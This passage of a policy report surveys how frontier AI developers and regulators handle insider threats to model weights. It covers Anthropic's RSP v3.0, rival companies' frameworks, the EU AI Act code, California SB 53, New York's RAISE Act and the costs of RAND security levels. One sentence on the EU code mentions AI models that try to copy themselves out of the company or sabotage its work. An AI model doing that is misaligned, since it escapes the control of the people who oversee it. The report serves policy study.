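Anthropic replaced the policy's basic structure in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the old version, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

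The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is much stricter about insiders than the 2025 footnote, but mainly in its recommendations for the industry. These apply once AI can replace a developer's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer then be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. It also recommends controls that bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", and security against theft at roughly RAND's SL4.

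Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, pursue ambitious security research, and collect records of all critical AI development work. It would use AI to search those records for problems, including worrying behaviour by human insiders and AI systems. It also plans to publish regular risk reports and have at least one outside expert review them.

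In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the attention to insiders and the mention of SL4. A developer now says publicly that its chief executive could be a threat, which is an improvement. But a recommendation to the industry doesn't protect anything until someone adopts it, and Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets rather than "hard commitments". The outside reviews could provide better evidence than the argument over cloud providers did, if the reviewers can test the controls on privileged staff, not just read about them.

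### The other large developers

OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it protected its weights with access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. The statement doesn't specify how much access a dishonest engineer would need before the programme could no longer stop them.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer could follow the first recommendation and still leave a model that helps with weapons exposed to a bribed employee. Google may well do more than the framework recommends, since its engineers developed several of the access controls that other companies now copy.

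Meta's February 2025 framework relies on limiting how many people have access to high-risk models. If a model reached the company's "high" risk level, Meta would limit access to a core research team, and at the "critical" level, to a small number of experts. This gives an attacker fewer people to target, but it doesn't address what happens if the attacker succeeds with one of them.

xAI's framework of August 2025 aims to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". An employee could fit that description, and xAI sued Xuechen Li the same month over files he had allegedly copied.

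These descriptions all come from the companies themselves. They show which threats a developer has considered, but not how many people can copy the weights, how often approvers refuse a request, or whether anyone has staged an insider theft as a test. A developer could publish this information without helping attackers much.

### Legal duties

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission's AI Office can fine developers that don't comply.

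The code of practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter explicitly covers insider threats. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to the weights, and for training on how to recognise these threats. It also covers models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

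California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", so the law covers insiders. But the law lets each company choose its own measures and doesn't require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the published framework, and the law protects some employees who report dangers.

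SB 53's incident reporting rules have a significant gap. A developer must report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, if it results in death or injury. A company that discovers an engineer has copied its weights may therefore have no duty under that provision to tell the state until someone is hurt or killed, when it may be too late to stop further misuse.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It closely follows California's law in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident rather than California's usual 15 days. An office within the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that investigated the Twitter attack, will oversee developers.

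The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also covers insider threats. It recommends that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from them, but this places no duty on companies. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself illegal.

CISA's guidance is also only advice. Security Today's *CISA expands insider threat guidance* (2026) reports that the revised guide warns of insiders who poison training data or alter a model's parameters, and that it advises employers on removing access when they dismiss someone. RAND based its SL3 insider programme partly on an earlier edition of the guide.

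The US government applies stricter rules to its own secrets. A 2011 presidential order, included in ODNI's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Docs* (2011), requires every agency that uses classified computer networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats, put a senior official in charge of it, and assess its own compliance. The order does not cover a private developer's model weights, even if they would be more useful to a foreign government than many classified files. The NSA's slow progress after Snowden shows that a legal duty doesn't guarantee good controls, but the duty did give an inspector general a standard to measure the agency against.

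### The cost of stronger security

Developers can adopt many basic controls cheaply, such as hardware keys and call-backs, and the argument is mostly about the higher security levels. Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, which would make SL4 a waste of money. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation, in which case SL5 would be a waste of money too.

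Even SL3 would slow some research, including safety research. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights and would break SL3's rules. The experts also disagreed about how many people need access. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes restricted tools like those that Google's engineers recommend, but someone has to build them and update them as research methods change.

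Limits on outgoing data were also hotly debated. Supporters thought a developer could impose them without much inconvenience, while opponents thought they would seriously disrupt legitimate work and still fail. A developer could settle part of this by measuring how much data its researchers need to take out in a normal month.

Stricter vetting also limits whom a developer can hire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards among the measures for their top levels. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so a developer that copied the whole system would lose many of its foreign researchers, some of them to rivals. It could instead adopt the checks on conduct and finances without the citizenship rule, although checking someone's history abroad would be harder.

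Commercial incentives alone are unlikely to produce the higher levels. According to Security Today, CISA cites an estimate that the average annual cost of insider incidents has risen to about $17.4 million. A company that considers only losses of that size has no reason to rebuild its data centres. The worst harm from stolen weights would fall mainly on people outside the company. A developer that slows its research to protect its weights may also fall behind rivals that don't, and Anthropic gave this argument for no longer promising to act alone. The argument has some force for SL4, but it is a weak reason to neglect cheap measures that barely slow research.

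Competition of this kind is one reason to involve governments, since a rule that binds every developer removes the advantage of weak security. The other reason is that companies lack some of the means to protect themselves. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies may be unable to carry out some measures at their top two levels without government help. An intelligence agency may know that a job applicant has met a foreign officer, or that a state has begun to threaten an employee's relatives. A company has no lawful way to find out most of this.

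Government help also brings risks. Officials who inspect a developer's defences or vet its staff become insiders, and a hostile state can recruit or threaten them too. A government might also use its position to obtain a model that the developer doesn't want to hand over. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations within their borders. A developer could accept intelligence about threats and help with vetting while ensuring that only its own quorum can copy its weights.
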